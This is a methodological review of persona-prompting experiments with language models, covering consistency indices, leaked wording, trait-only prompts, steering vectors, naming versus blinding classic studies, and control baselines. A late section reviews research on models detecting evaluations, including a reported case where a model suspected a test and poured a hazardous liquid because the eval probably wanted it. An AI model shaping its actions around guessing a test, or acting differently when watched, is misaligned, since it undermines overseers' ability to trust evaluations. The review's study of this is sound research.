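BCI = [*r*(medical, IT) + *r*(medical, crime) + *r*(IT, crime)]/3.

Suppose a persona spends 40 percent of its actions talking in the medical story, where the mean is 30 and the standard deviation is 10. Its score for talking is +1. If it talks 10 percent of the time in the IT story, where the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 4, its score is again +1, although it talks far less. Now suppose there are only three features, talking, reading and testing, and the persona's profile is (+1, −1, 0) in both stories but (−1, 0, +1) in the crime story. The medical and IT profiles correlate perfectly, and each correlates −0.5 with the crime profile. The BCI is the average of these three correlations, (1 − 0.5 − 0.5)/3 = 0, even though the profile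 carried over fully between the medical and IT stories.

A correlation also ignores the size of an effect. Without noise, a persona's BCI would stay the same even if its influence shrank to a tenth in every story. But with a limited number of sessions, noise soon outweighs a small effect and pulls the index towards zero. A fall in BCI can therefore mean either that the persona affects behaviour differently in each story or that its effect is weaker.

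The researchers attribute high BCI scores to behavioural anchors, which they define as features on which the persona differs from the story's mean by more than 0.3 standard deviations, in the same direction in all three stories. The number of anchors accounts for 65 percent of the variation in BCI across the 30 combinations of model and persona. Much of this relationship comes from how BCI is calculated, because a feature that deviates the same way in every story tends to raise the correlations that make up the index. The claim that anchors come from concrete words in the prompt needs an experimental test.

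### Taking out "conversation" and "discussion"

The experiment used the social collaborative persona, whose description begins "Strongly prefers learning through conversation and discussion." The rewritten version begins "Values collaborative epistemic exchange and dialogic sense-making." In both versions, the character looks for shared understanding before turning to written sources. The reminder changed too, from "Start with conversations to get oriented" to "Initiate through collaborative sense-making to establish orientation". GPT-4o played 63 sessions with each version.

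Consistency fell from .22 to .01. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from −.38 to −.04, so it excludes zero, but not by much. Most of the loss came from a single pair of stories:

| | Original persona | Rewritten persona |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, medical and IT | −.23 | −.18 |
| Correlation, medical and crime | +.13 | −.02 |
| Correlation, IT and crime | +.76 | +.22 |
| BCI | +.22 | +.01 |
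| Talking score, medical | +0.31 | +0.12 |
| Talking score, IT | +0.88 | +0.34 |
| Talking score, crime | +0.72 | +0.15 |

The talking scores are easier to interpret than the BCI. The rewritten persona still talked more than average in every story, but the increase was only about a fifth to two fifths as large as the original.

There wasn't much consistency to remove, however. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the persona labels at random, 5 percent of the shuffles gave a BCI above .33, so a score of .22 could easily arise by chance. The same persona scored .80 with Llama, so testing the rewrite on that model would have been more convincing.

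They repeated the test on a "coverage-focused" persona, which wants to "examine each available resource once". Removing the concrete wording lowered its BCI from .862 to .370, a larger and statistically much clearer drop than the social persona's. However, the starting value is hard to reconcile with the paper's main results, which give the same persona a BCI of almost exactly zero on GPT-4o. The drop came from the two pairs that include the medical story, while the correlation between IT and crime, which had collapsed for the social persona, stayed above .8.

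The obscurity of the new text is a bigger problem for the conclusion. "Gravitates toward intersubjective knowledge construction" removes the word "conversation", but it is also the sort of sentence readers skip. GPT-4o could surely paraphrase it if asked, but twenty turns into an investigation, it may not connect "dialogic sense-making" with talking to the butler. If it doesn't, the persona will lose its effect because the model no longer applies the description, whether that effect came from a real disposition or a leaked word.

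Two more versions of the prompt would help separate these explanations. One would be plain but leave out the words that name the action, for example "Likes working things out with other people and wants to know what they think first." The other would keep those words but surround them with jargon, for example "Evinces a predilection for epistemic acquisition through conversation and discussion." If difficulty is the cause, the plain version should still produce a lot of talking and the jargon version should not. If the words are the cause, the reverse should happen.

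Even that wouldn't strictly isolate the effect of vocabulary, because neither version of the original experiment contains the word "talk". "Conversation" is a hint only if the model knows that it is related in meaning to "talk". The rewrite also removed an instruction, "Start with conversations", about what the agent should do first in every stage. The drop in talking could come from losing the hint, the instruction or the clarity, because the experiment changed all three at once.

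### Orders, codes and word counts

Wang and colleagues also tried directives that left nothing to infer, requiring at least 60 percent of actions to be of one type, either reading, talking or testing. In eight of the nine combinations of directive and story, GPT-4o did more of the required action. The size of the increase depended on the story, and the share of the required action still varied by 17 to 27 percentage points between stories. The order to test had no effect in the crime story. The researchers think the story had already pushed testing as high as it would go, but tests made up only about a fifth of actions there, far below the required 60 percent. The limit of one use per source may have left the agent with too few tests to run.

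If even an explicit order works unevenly across stories, an uneven persona effect could still be instruction-following. A consistent effect wouldn't establish a trait either, because every story offers the same four actions, and a persona that mentions conversation could lead the model to choose "talk" each time. The stories are therefore not the held-out tasks needed to show a trait effect.

In another test, the researchers kept the prompts the same but replaced the action names on the menu with neutral labels, so "read" became ACTION_ALPHA, "talk" became ACTION_BETA, and so on. The story still influenced which actions were chosen, in some cases more strongly. Talking in the medical story rose from 31.0 to 51.8 percent of actions, while reading remained about as dominant in the IT story. Testing rose in the crime story, but this could be chance because there were only 21 sessions, seven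 per story. These results rule out the menu's verbs as the cause of the story effect, although the stories still contain patients, server logs and alibis, which can suggest what to do.

The same change would make a good test of lexical leakage in personas. It leaves the character description intact and readable, so a failure to understand it couldn't explain a drop. But 21 sessions are too few to compare ten personas, and the reported results cover only the stories. The neutral option labels in Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma are closer to such a test.

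Finally, to test whether action words predict which personas carry over, the researchers counted words such as "read", "discussion" and "verify" in each description and compared the count with how well a classifier recognised that persona in a new story. The correlation ranged from .38 to .55 across models and was not statistically significant in any of them. BCI correlated more strongly, at .68 to .76. This suggests that personas don't carry over merely because their descriptions contain more action words.

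This is weak evidence against leakage, though, because with ten personas a correlation of .55 can easily fail to reach significance. BCI also has an unfair advantage over the word count, because it comes from the same recorded behaviour that the classifier tries to recognise, while the word count uses only the prompt. The count did have some value, since the five personas with the most action words were recognised 16.2 percent of the time, compared with 13.1 percent for five chosen at random.

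The word list omits "move", one of the four actions, and includes "thorough" and "systematic", which name no action in the game. The "quick intuitive" persona supposedly contains no action words, but its description has the phrase "move on rather than lingering" and its reminder includes "move efficiently". This persona has the second-highest BCI and is the researchers' main example of consistency without action words. Still, moving on from a topic is not the same as walking to the pantry, so counting shared words reveals little about whether a persona names an action.

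Wang and colleagues advise developers who want an agent to behave the same way in different settings to use concrete action words, such as "prioritize reading documents" instead of "be thorough". This is sensible advice for developers, but it undermines the use of these personas as evidence about traits. The researchers kept explicit directives out of the personas because directives would make the transfer of behaviour between stories trivial. The more closely a persona follows their advice, the more it resembles such a directive, and the less its consistency is evidence of a disposition.

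### A surgical chair with and without rules

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) made a cleaner comparison using a simulated spine surgery department of seven agents. They gave it 20 published cases in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. They generated the reports on each patient once and replayed them word for word in every run, varying only the prompts for the chair, who makes the decision, and the chair's deputy. The chair was autocratic, avoidant or consultative, or had no persona.

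Each persona has two versions. One consists of rules of conduct. For example, the autocratic chair must reject objections briskly and leave out elaborate contingency plans. The other describes only character and motives, under the heading "These are traits of your character, not instructions". To keep out anything about the decision itself, this version has a list of banned words, including "surgery", "operate", "test", "family", "delay", "wait" and "objection". The result is plain English, unlike the jargon in the mystery games: "You are anxious by temperament, and you are drawn to avoiding what you fear."

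Without a persona, the chair decided to operate immediately in 57 percent of runs. Under the rules, the autocratic chair did so in 93 percent and the avoidant chair in 2 percent. With traits alone, the autocratic chair did so in 77.5 percent and the avoidant chair in 15 percent. The trait descriptions kept 57 percent of the autocratic effect and 76 percent of the avoidant one. The consultative persona made no statistically detectable difference in either version.

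More than half of the effect therefore remained without the words that name the decision, and with a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, as the chair. Bai and colleagues also broke each persona into components and checked them one at a time. The table gives a selection, with the line from the trait description that comes closest to implying each behaviour.

| Persona and behaviour | Closest line in the trait description | No persona | Rules | Traits only |
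|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocratic: operates now | "you can cut through noise quickly" | 57% | 93% | 77.5% |
| Autocratic: leaves warning signs unaddressed | "inclined to stop weighing further evidence" | 50.0% | 71.8% | 50.1% |
| Autocratic: plan includes a fallback | None | 98% | 40% | 100% |
| Avoidant: investigates further first | "you tend to freeze" | 42% | 95% | 82.5% |
| Avoidant: tests ordered per run | "drawn to avoiding what you fear" | 2.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
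| Avoidant: involves the family in deciding | "spreading that weight across as many people as possible" | 0% | 78% | 7.5% |
| Consultative: rounds of discussion | "hard to bring things to a close" | 1.07 | 1.85 | 1.45 |

Several of the surviving effects are close to paraphrases of the trait description. A chair who finds it "hard to bring things to a close" holds longer discussions, and one who tends to freeze when a bold call is needed puts off the operation. Even with "delay" and "wait" banned, the descriptions still imply these actions, so the model could be following an implied instruction, as it could in Bose's conformity task.

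But implication doesn't explain every result. The autocratic description strongly implies that the chair stops weighing evidence, yet that chair addressed warning signs exactly as often as a chair with no persona. The avoidant chair was supposed to spread responsibility as widely as possible, but it rarely handed the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues point out that ignoring warning signs, dropping the fallback plan and handing the decision to the family would all break norms of clinical practice. They suggest that safety training may suppress such behaviour unless the prompt orders it, and propose repeating the test on models with less of this training. Kao and Volkova's models fit the same pattern, since they resisted low agreeableness when the prompt only named the trait.

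The rules told the avoidant chair to prefer the option without surgery, but it chose conservative treatment in only 3 percent of runs and more investigation in nearly all the others. The model seems to have combined this instruction with its own judgement of what these patients needed.

The two versions differ in content as well as vocabulary, so the 57 and 76 percent don't estimate how much of the persona effect is due to a trait. The rules prescribe conduct, while the trait version adds motives such as wounded self-esteem and fear of blame, and a chair can be autocratic without either. The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's, so the effects reflect both changes together. A second wording of the rules gave similar results on ten of the cases, but it kept the same orders, so it can't test whether their content leaks the action.

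### Deleting a cue from inside the model

Researchers can also try to remove the cue after the model has read it. A steering vector is a direction in a model's internal activations that experimenters add as the model runs to strengthen or weaken a tendency. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built such vectors for risk-taking in four small open-weight models. They derived some from task instructions such as "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible". In one task, turning over more cards can win more but risks a loss, so this instruction mixes an attitude to risk with a plain hint to choose large numbers.

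To separate the two, the researchers found twelve directions that stand for surface features, including large quantities, the wording of the task and the format of the answer. They then subtracted whatever the steering vector *v* had in common with them:

*v*′ = *v* − Σ*ᵢ* (*v* · *qᵢ*) *qᵢ*,

where the *qᵢ* are perpendicular directions of length 1 that together cover the twelve. The task-instruction vectors kept only 32 percent of their effect on behaviour, with a 95 percent interval from 18 to 47, and most of the loss came from the quantity cues. Vectors built from the model's own choices in the task, without any instruction, kept 74 percent.

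The model's trouble with jargon can't explain this result, because no obscure rewrite is involved. The result is still ambiguous, though. Taking risks in this game means turning over more cards, so subtracting "more" may remove part of the behaviour along with the shortcut, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge.

They also built vectors from descriptions of risk-takers or general personality profiles that never mention the task. These vectors changed what the models said about themselves in 31 of 40 comparisons, but in all 40 comparisons on behaviour they had no more effect than random directions. This result is much less encouraging than the one from the surgical chairs, but the experiments differ. The models here are far smaller, and they were steered with added vectors instead of prompts. The chair descriptions were also written for someone who makes decisions in a group and fit the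 task closely, whereas a love of thrills is only loosely related to a card game.

### When another phrase carries the same information

Deleting a phrase can fail if the rest of the prompt reveals the same information. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) simulated the European Social Survey by having models answer 42 questions as respondents from 30 countries. The full background text included a region code that begins with the country's code. Removing only the sentence that names the country would have left the country in the prompt, so Wang omitted the region from both sides of that comparison. Wang also had to remove seven variables from an earlier version of the background texts because they overlapped with the survey questions.

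With those precautions, the simulated country averages had a median correlation of −0.03 with the real ones when the prompt gave only gender, age and birth year. Adding the country's name raised it to 0.52, and richer profiles brought no consistent improvement. The models were still almost useless at predicting individuals. An experimenter who tested only the full profile and saw the countries ranked correctly might have attributed the result to the respondents' education, income or politics.

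Chuyao Wang tested most groups of variables twice, by adding each group to a short profile and by removing it from the full one. Persona experiments could do the same. If "warm" and "cooperative" both encourage sharing, removing just one of them from a long description may change nothing, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

Some game studies vary persona phrases less systematically. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), which tests models on positions from the board game Ludo, the "greedy" persona had the strongest effects overall. The researchers think this is because it gives a concrete goal, to "advance toward home", while other personas only describe a style. But an "aggressive" persona had the highest single score, and telling the model Haiku to play safely raised its rate of capturing pieces from 66 to 88 percent. *NetworkGames* (2025) reports that agents with different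 personality types still behaved differently in games of cooperation after the researchers removed the opponent's type from the prompt. Reactions to the opponent's label therefore can't fully explain the differences, but each agent's own description remained in the prompt.

The experiment that most clearly separates vocabulary from meaning uses an invented trait name, which Ren and colleagues defined as a liking for options with more variable outcomes. The name has no associations from training, so any effect it has must come from the definition. It still shifted the models' answers by 0.89 (on a scale from −2 to 2) on 17 questions outside the domain of risk, several of them about things like fonts, avatars and wallpaper. When the definition limited the trait to risk, the shift fell to about 0.2.

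A definition about variable outcomes contains no words about wallpaper, so the models must have connected the two through what they associate with people who like risk. No list of banned words would have prevented this.

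## Telling the model what is being tested, or keeping it blind

A persona prompt with no leaked wording can still come with clues to the result the researcher expects. The most obvious clue is the name of the study. The system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before the task) in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives a weaker clue. It begins "You are a participant in a decision-making study," which tells the model that it is in an experiment but not what the hypothesis is.

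A famous scenario can reveal the hypothesis even when the prompt doesn't state it, because the model's training data probably included discussion of the scenario. Lin warns that familiar test items and formats can produce "recognition-based responding", in which the answers reflect what the model learned about the test during training.

A model can also infer what is being tested from contrasts between questions, as when one conversation describes the same gamble first in lives saved and then in lives lost. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) lists minimal demand effects and neutral instructions among the principles of experiments on people. It also reviews 12 published experiments on models and finds that four put several questions to each simulated subject, which makes such comparisons possible. Using separate conversations removes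 this clue, but a persona that obviously fits the task can still hint at what is being tested.

### Five classic experiments, named and blind

Bose built PsyAgentBench, the source of the conformity results in the opening section, to measure how much these clues matter. Each experiment has a named condition, in which the system prompt identifies the experiment, for example as a replication of the Asch conformity experiment, and a blind condition, in which the same task appears as a routine exercise without psychological vocabulary.

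The content also varies between the original textbook task and an invented version that keeps the task's structure but replaces its material. The invented versions replace Asch's lines with strings of symbols, general-knowledge quantities with made-up commodities, and a disease outbreak with a fictional logistics failure. Bose can't check what is in the training data, so the invented material is only probably new to the models.

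Bose tested 12 conditions, combining two kinds of prompt, two kinds of content and three persona settings (agreeable, disagreeable and none). Each condition was run with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items per seed. The released data contain 41,904 trials, including those from two other experiments that didn't work as intended.

Three of the completed experiments tested anchoring, framing and sunk cost. Anchoring is the influence of a suggested number on a later estimate. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the model gave that number as its estimate. Framing is the tendency to prefer a sure outcome to a gamble more often when the options are described as gains than as losses. Sunk cost is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what one has already spent on it. The table shows results for gpt-oss-120B without a persona, next to the human figures Bose used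 for comparison.

| Effect | People | Blind, textbook | Named, textbook | Blind, invented | Named, invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity rate | 37% | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 39.2% |
| Anchoring index | 0.49 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing: difference in sure choices | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost: difference in continuing | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the blind condition, gpt-oss-120B never conformed. Naming the experiment raised its conformity to 83.3 percent with the original lines and 39.2 percent with symbols. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B stayed below 1 percent in all four conditions. Each rate comes from 120 trials, so a model that never conformed in a condition could still have a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

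The jump seems to have occurred because gpt-oss-120B was producing the result for which the experiment is famous. Misjudging the lines doesn't explain it, because the model often gave the correct length and then wrote that it would follow the group anyway. Remembering the published statistics doesn't explain it well either, since the model conformed more than twice as often as people do.

Bose acknowledges a simpler possibility, which is that the word "conformity" in the label "Asch conformity experiment" works as an instruction to conform. A label such as "a replication of Asch's line-judgment study" would identify the experiment without naming the response.

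Naming an experiment doesn't always produce its textbook result. The sunk-cost effect was exactly zero in nine of the 12 conditions and never exceeded 0.019 in either direction. This may be partly because the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which made the error unlikely whatever the prompt called the study. The term "sunk cost" could also act as a warning, since people mostly use it when telling someone to ignore past spending.

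Anchoring depended on whether the model could answer without the suggested number. It answered general-knowledge questions correctly and ignored the number. For an invented commodity, the suggested number was the only information available, and Bose points out that using it is arguably rational. People often know something about an answer without being sure of it, but the experiment had no questions that tested this middle case.

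The framing effect was larger with invented content than with the textbook disease problem. A model that was only repeating the published figure should have shown the opposite. But the model may have learned that framing experiments in general are supposed to show a difference between gains and losses, and replacing the familiar details with invented ones doesn't remove that knowledge. Bose also used only one scenario of each kind, so the larger effect could come from the particular stories.

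In the fifth experiment, which involved dividing points between arbitrary groups, naming the study raised refusals from 14.4 to 23.8 percent when the groups were based on preferences for Klee or Kandinsky. It lowered them from 19.4 to 10.0 percent when a coin toss had assigned people to groups with nonsense names. Bose suggests that in the second case the label made it clear that the task was a harmless exercise. Favouritism can only be measured in the answers that remain after refusals, so the named and blind samples are filtered differently. Bose's program didn't recognise curly apostrophes and counted refusals as unreadable output, which nearly hid the problem.

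### What the personas changed

In the named condition, the agreeable persona raised Llama 3.3 70B's conformity to 46.2 percent on the line task but only 3.8 percent on the symbol task. The smaller Llama model conformed 10.0 percent of the time on the line task and 2.2 percent on the symbol task. These results look much more like recall of one famous experiment than an effect of agreeableness, because a liking for group harmony should apply to symbols as well as lines. A researcher who had run only the line task could easily have reported that agreeableness makes Llama conform.

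The symbol task was also harder for the Llama models, which had error rates of up to 10 percent when working alone. The added difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop, because a harder task should make a model rely more on the group.

The agreeable persona had a more general effect on gpt-oss-120B. With it, the model conformed on 96.7 percent of line trials and 85.8 percent of symbol trials. Without a persona, it conformed on 39.2 percent of symbol trials, so the persona more than doubled conformity on unfamiliar material. Recall of the line task can't explain that increase, but the prompt still named the experiment. The paper's tables don't give the agreeable persona's conformity rate in the blind condition, which matters most for judging whether there is a trait effect.

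The framing results do include personas in both conditions, and there the label made an enormous difference. Let *F* be the framing effect under a given persona. The gap between personas is then

*G* = *F*(agreeable) − *F*(disagreeable).

For the textbook problem, *G* was −0.02 in the blind condition and 0.88 in the named one. For the invented problem, it was 0.18 and 0.99. Almost all of the increase came from the disagreeable persona. When the prompt named the study, this persona reversed the effect, to −0.32 with textbook content and −0.46 with invented content, so the model gambled more often when the options were described as gains.

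Neither persona sentence mentions gains, losses or risk, and nothing about disagreeable people suggests such a reversal. One plausible explanation is a demand effect in reverse, in which the model used its knowledge of what a framing study is supposed to find and had a character "comfortable disagreeing with others" do the opposite. That can't be the whole explanation, because even in the blind condition the disagreeable persona reduced sure choices from nearly 100 percent to about 50, and with invented content it showed a small reversal of 0.14, slightly more than chance would usually produce.

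The reciprocity task, one of the two that didn't work as intended, shows the opposite pattern. Whether the model granted the peer's request depended on the persona, with or without a favour first, and neither the label nor the content made any difference. Bose calls this "persona dominance", because a favour can't change the answer when the persona already determines it. Only the runs without a persona could measure the favour's effect, and it changed direction between versions. A favour made compliance 1.23 times as likely in the named textbook version and 0.77 times as likely in the blind invented one.

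This large persona effect doesn't depend on the label, so it can't be explained by the model recognizing a named study. But this is also the case where the prompt comes closest to giving the answer. The table compares the wording of the two persona sentences with each outcome.

| Task | Wording that bears on the answer | Effect of the personas on gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | "values group harmony highly"; "comfortable disagreeing with others" | Agreeable raises it, disagreeable removes it |
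| Granting a request | "warm, cooperative" | Always granted or almost never |
| Favouring one's own group | "group harmony", loosely | Disagreeable reduces it |
| Anchoring | "skeptical", as an attitude to a suggested number | Disagreeable reduces it slightly |
| Framing | None | Disagreeable reverses it, mainly when the study is named |
| Sunk cost | None | None |

Bose makes no claim about agreeableness, both because of this overlap and because a one-sentence prompt is not a validated way to induce a personality. The framing result has no such overlap, but no theory of agreeableness predicts it. Bose also observes that the personas can't simply be raising or lowering suggestibility, because then their effects on the different tasks should move together.

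### The tests Bose has not run

Several tests that are still missing would help separate these explanations. Bose's design document already specifies a persona that describes behaviour without using words that overlap with the outcomes. Like other rewordings, this would test for leaked words but would not distinguish an implied instruction from a disposition.

Another test would give the model the wrong label, for example by calling the conformity task a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, any mention of a psychology experiment might be enough to cause conformity. If it didn't, the correct label would matter, either because it identifies Asch's study or because it contains the word "conformity". A label that identifies the study without using that word would separate those two possibilities. A wrong label would also test the contrarian explanation of the framing reversal.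 If the model is doing the opposite of what the label suggests the study will find, the reversal should disappear when the label no longer indicates that result.

Bose also wants to know whether a model recognizes an experiment from its structure alone. The blind textbook condition partly answers this, since three lines and a unanimous group without a label produced no conformity. Testing the name-only persona mentioned earlier would show whether the drop in refusals under both personas depends on any trait content.

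The paper has one author, and its main evidence comes from one model, since only the conformity experiment used the Llama models. All runs used one provider and a temperature of 0.7, and the analysis doesn't account for the similarity between answers to the same item. Bose fixed the human comparison figures before collecting data but dropped a planned overall score after seeing the results, because it hid the differences between effects. The jump from 0 to 83.3 percent is too large for most of these problems to explain, but it is unclear how common such jumps are, since neither Llama model showed one.

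### Recognising a study without being told

*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested recognition more directly. It rebuilt 12 classic studies for simulated participants and scored the probability that the model data and the human data supported the same conclusion about whether an effect exists, with 1 meaning certain agreement.

For two of the studies, they reworded the materials or replaced names with generic descriptions, and ran four models on each version. One was Joshua Knobe's study, which found that people are much more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful. The score fell only from 0.968 to 0.924 with new wording and 0.916 with names replaced. The other was a trust game, in which one player sends money that triples on the way and the recipient decides how much to return. Its score fell from 0.352 to 0.321 with new wording and 0.345 with names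 replaced.

Liu and colleagues also asked two models, after they had done the tasks, whether they could identify the source.

| Model | Identified Knobe's study | Agreement with people | Identified the trust game | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 0.998 | 95% | 0.293 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5% | 0.997 | 65% | 0.353 |

A model could apparently reproduce an effect without naming the study, or name the study without reproducing its result. This counts against the simple idea that models succeed at classic experiments because they recognise them. But the test was small, and a model may have learned the usual answer to a story without learning where the story came from. The reworded materials also kept the structure, quantities and response options of the originals, so a model could still follow a learned script.

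These results fit Bose's better than they might seem to. gpt-oss-120B was very probably trained on descriptions of Asch's experiment, yet it didn't conform until the prompt named the experiment. Training on a study doesn't seem to be enough to make a model act on what it learned, and an explicit label may work more like an instruction to do so. For persona experiments, this makes naming the study a more serious problem than using a familiar task. But the Llama results show that a familiar task can matter a great deal when a label and a suggestive persona are both present.

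### The case for telling the model the design

Gui and Toubia (2023) argue in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* that blinding creates its own problem, which the pricing example in the opening section illustrated. When a researcher changes a price, the simulated customer's past and surroundings can change too, whereas a real customer's would stay the same.

They tested this with 40 grocery products at 11 prices each, from zero to twice the normal price. They asked about 1,000 Americans whether they would buy each product at a randomly chosen price, and asked GPT-4o-mini the same question 50 times for each product and price. Fewer people said they would buy as the price rose, while the simulated demand first rose and then fell.

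To find out why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in details that the prompt had left blank. When the product's price was higher, the model filled in higher past prices, higher competing prices, and more days until the product expired. These are reasonable guesses about real shops, where expensive goods are often sold alongside other expensive goods, but they confound an experiment meant to change only one price.

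Let *D* be the price and *Y* the decision to buy. The experimenter wants P(*Y* | do(*D*)), the probability of a purchase when somebody sets the price and leaves everything else alone. Ordinary sales records give P(*Y* | *D*), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be *D*. A prompt that says only "The product is priced at $8" could refer to either probability. The two differ, so no model can estimate both correctly from that prompt.

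A simple linear model shows the size of the error. Suppose *Y* = β*D* + *U*, where β is the real effect of the price and *U* is everything else that affects the decision. Comparing purchases across prices gives

*b* = β + Cov(*U*, *D*)/Var(*D*).

If the model responds to a higher price as if competitors were also more expensive, *U* rises with *D* and the second term is positive. That term can cancel a negative β, so higher prices appear to have no negative effect.

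Stating the missing details in the prompt is an imperfect remedy. When the prompt gave the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, that price became so prominent that simulated customers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and never if it cost more. Longer descriptions of the customer helped only up to a point. With 14 demographic facts, the average error in purchase probability was 0.225. Adding a score for how readily the person spends money cut the error to 0.097, but it rose to 0.193 when the profile was expanded to 30 characteristics, including the Big Five.

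Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to tell the model about the design. Their prompt explains that the price is drawn at random from a stated range, and that the customer sees only one price and doesn't know about the randomisation. This reduced errors for every model they tested, by between 1 and more than 60 percent. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which still leaves the simulated purchase rates about 40 percentage points off. Fine-tuning the model on human answers helped far more. It cut the error on new product types to 0.134 when the design wasn't mentioned, and to 0.113 when both the training examples and the test prompts described it.

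The informed prompt explains the randomisation, but it also changes the model's role. The blind prompt begins "You, AI, are a customer", while the informed one begins "You, AI, are an expert in predicting customer behavior", so some of the improvement may come from the new role. A fairer comparison would explain the randomisation to a model in the customer's role, or omit the explanation for a model in the expert's role.

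The new role also changes what the experiment measures. If a model correctly predicts an agreeable person's choice, that doesn't show that it would behave agreeably under a persona prompt. The model may also base its prediction on common beliefs about agreeable people, or on textbook economics in the pricing task. Its agreement with human results is more convincing when people did something that neither those beliefs nor textbook economics would predict.

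Bose disagrees with Gui and Toubia less than the words "named" and "unblinded" suggest. Bose's label tells the model which effect to expect but not what varies between conditions, whereas Gui and Toubia disclose the variation without the result they expect. A pricing study can nominally keep the expected effect from the model while disclosing what varies, though everyone knows that people buy less when prices rise. This is harder with a persona. A prompt explaining that agreeableness was assigned at random, and that age, job and politics were not affected, would remove some unwanted inferences, but it would also tell the model exactly which attribute is supposed to matter.

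Whether to tell the model what is being tested depends on the research question. Someone simulating the agreeable people in a real population may want the model to fill in the other ways they tend to differ from everyone else. Those differences can confound a claim that agreeableness itself changes a choice. A researcher making that claim could run the experiment both blind and with the design explained, and should be wary of an effect that appears in only one version.

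### Whether models notice tests, and what they do about it

Blinding could also fail because models notice on their own that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which was which. The chance that a model scored a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each company's closed models, the newest did best.

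The benchmark measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show that they consider the possibility unprompted. Their answers also depend heavily on the question's wording. On the same transcripts from two benchmarks, GPT-5.4 almost never chose "test" when asked about the conversation's motivation, but did so about 90 percent of the time or more when asked about its origin. A persona researcher who asks a model afterwards whether it recognised the experiment should therefore word the question in several ways.

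Models seldom mention tests in their visible reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) is fairly close to a persona experiment, because its prompts contain hints about someone's preferences. Eleven of its 15 models treated the task as a test in fewer than 5 percent of cases in every condition. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can notice something without mentioning it, so such counts are a lower bound on how often models notice a test.

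Evidence on how this changes behaviour is mixed, and most of it comes from safety tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff added remarks about being tested to a model's reasoning and found little effect on its answers. The same review cites Aranguri and Bloom's finding that awareness of a test made Kimi K2.5 refuse more often. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises an earlier study by Abdelnabi and Salem, in which changing test awareness inside the models shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions.

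*SayDo* (2026), which tests whether models control robots safely, includes an episode that illustrates why the direction is hard to predict. A model asked to pour a hazardous liquid suspected a simulated test and considered that refusing might be correct. It then reasoned that "the eval probably wants the pour done" and poured. The model recognised the test but had to guess what the testers wanted. A persona prompt can supply that information, because a character description usually suggests which choice would count as a success.

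What a model knows about testing can also affect its behavior even if it never mentions a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that models trained on documents about how evaluations work scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Descriptions of psychology experiments in ordinary training data could have a similar effect.

Test awareness biases a comparison between personas only when it affects them differently, since a shift common to both cancels out. This can happen if one character tries to please the experimenter and the other tries to defy them. Bose's framing results seem to be such a case, since naming the study widened the gap between personas from almost nothing to 0.88. A researcher who had used only the named version would have seen a very large persona effect, with nothing in the data to suggest that it depended on naming the study.

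## Neutral personas and reworded personas as controls

Comparing a single persona with an empty prompt can be misleading. In Bose's point-dividing task, the refusal rate fell from 23.8 percent without a persona to about 2 percent with either an agreeable or a disagreeable one. A researcher who tested only one of these personas would have concluded that its trait cuts refusals by 21.3 percentage points (agreeable) or 21.9 points (disagreeable). Only the 0.6-point difference between the two personas bears on agreeableness.

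Refusals also affect Bose's measure of favouritism, which uses only the answers that remain. If the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have split the points evenly, the runs without a persona will show more favouritism, even if personas have no effect on how it divides points.

A model given no persona also has traits, those of the assistant its developer trained. Without a persona, the OpenAI models that Sakai and colleagues tested scored well above the human average for agreeableness, so an agreeable persona has little room to raise that score, and a disagreeable one has much more room to lower it.

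### What each baseline removes

Comparing opposite personas cancels any shift they share, but it can't show which of the two changed the model's behaviour. In Sakai and colleagues' games, low agreeableness mattered more than high, and detecting an asymmetry like this requires a third condition. Researchers can choose from several such conditions, each of which holds something different constant.

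| Baseline | What it shares with a trait persona | What the comparison removes | What the baseline may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | The task | Choices the model would make anyway | The default assistant's character |
| "You are a helpful assistant" | A sentence that assigns a role | The effect of assigning any role | Helpfulness, which is close to agreeableness |
| A bare name | A particular person | The effect of answering as somebody | Guesses about sex, age and country |
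| An irrelevant trait | A person with a stated characteristic | The effect of describing a person at all | Anything the model associates with that characteristic |
| Length-matched text about something else | The amount of text before the task | The effect of extra text | The topic of the text |

Neutral baselines do not control for instruction-following, leaked wording or caricature, because all three depend on the content of the trait description, which a neutral baseline leaves out.

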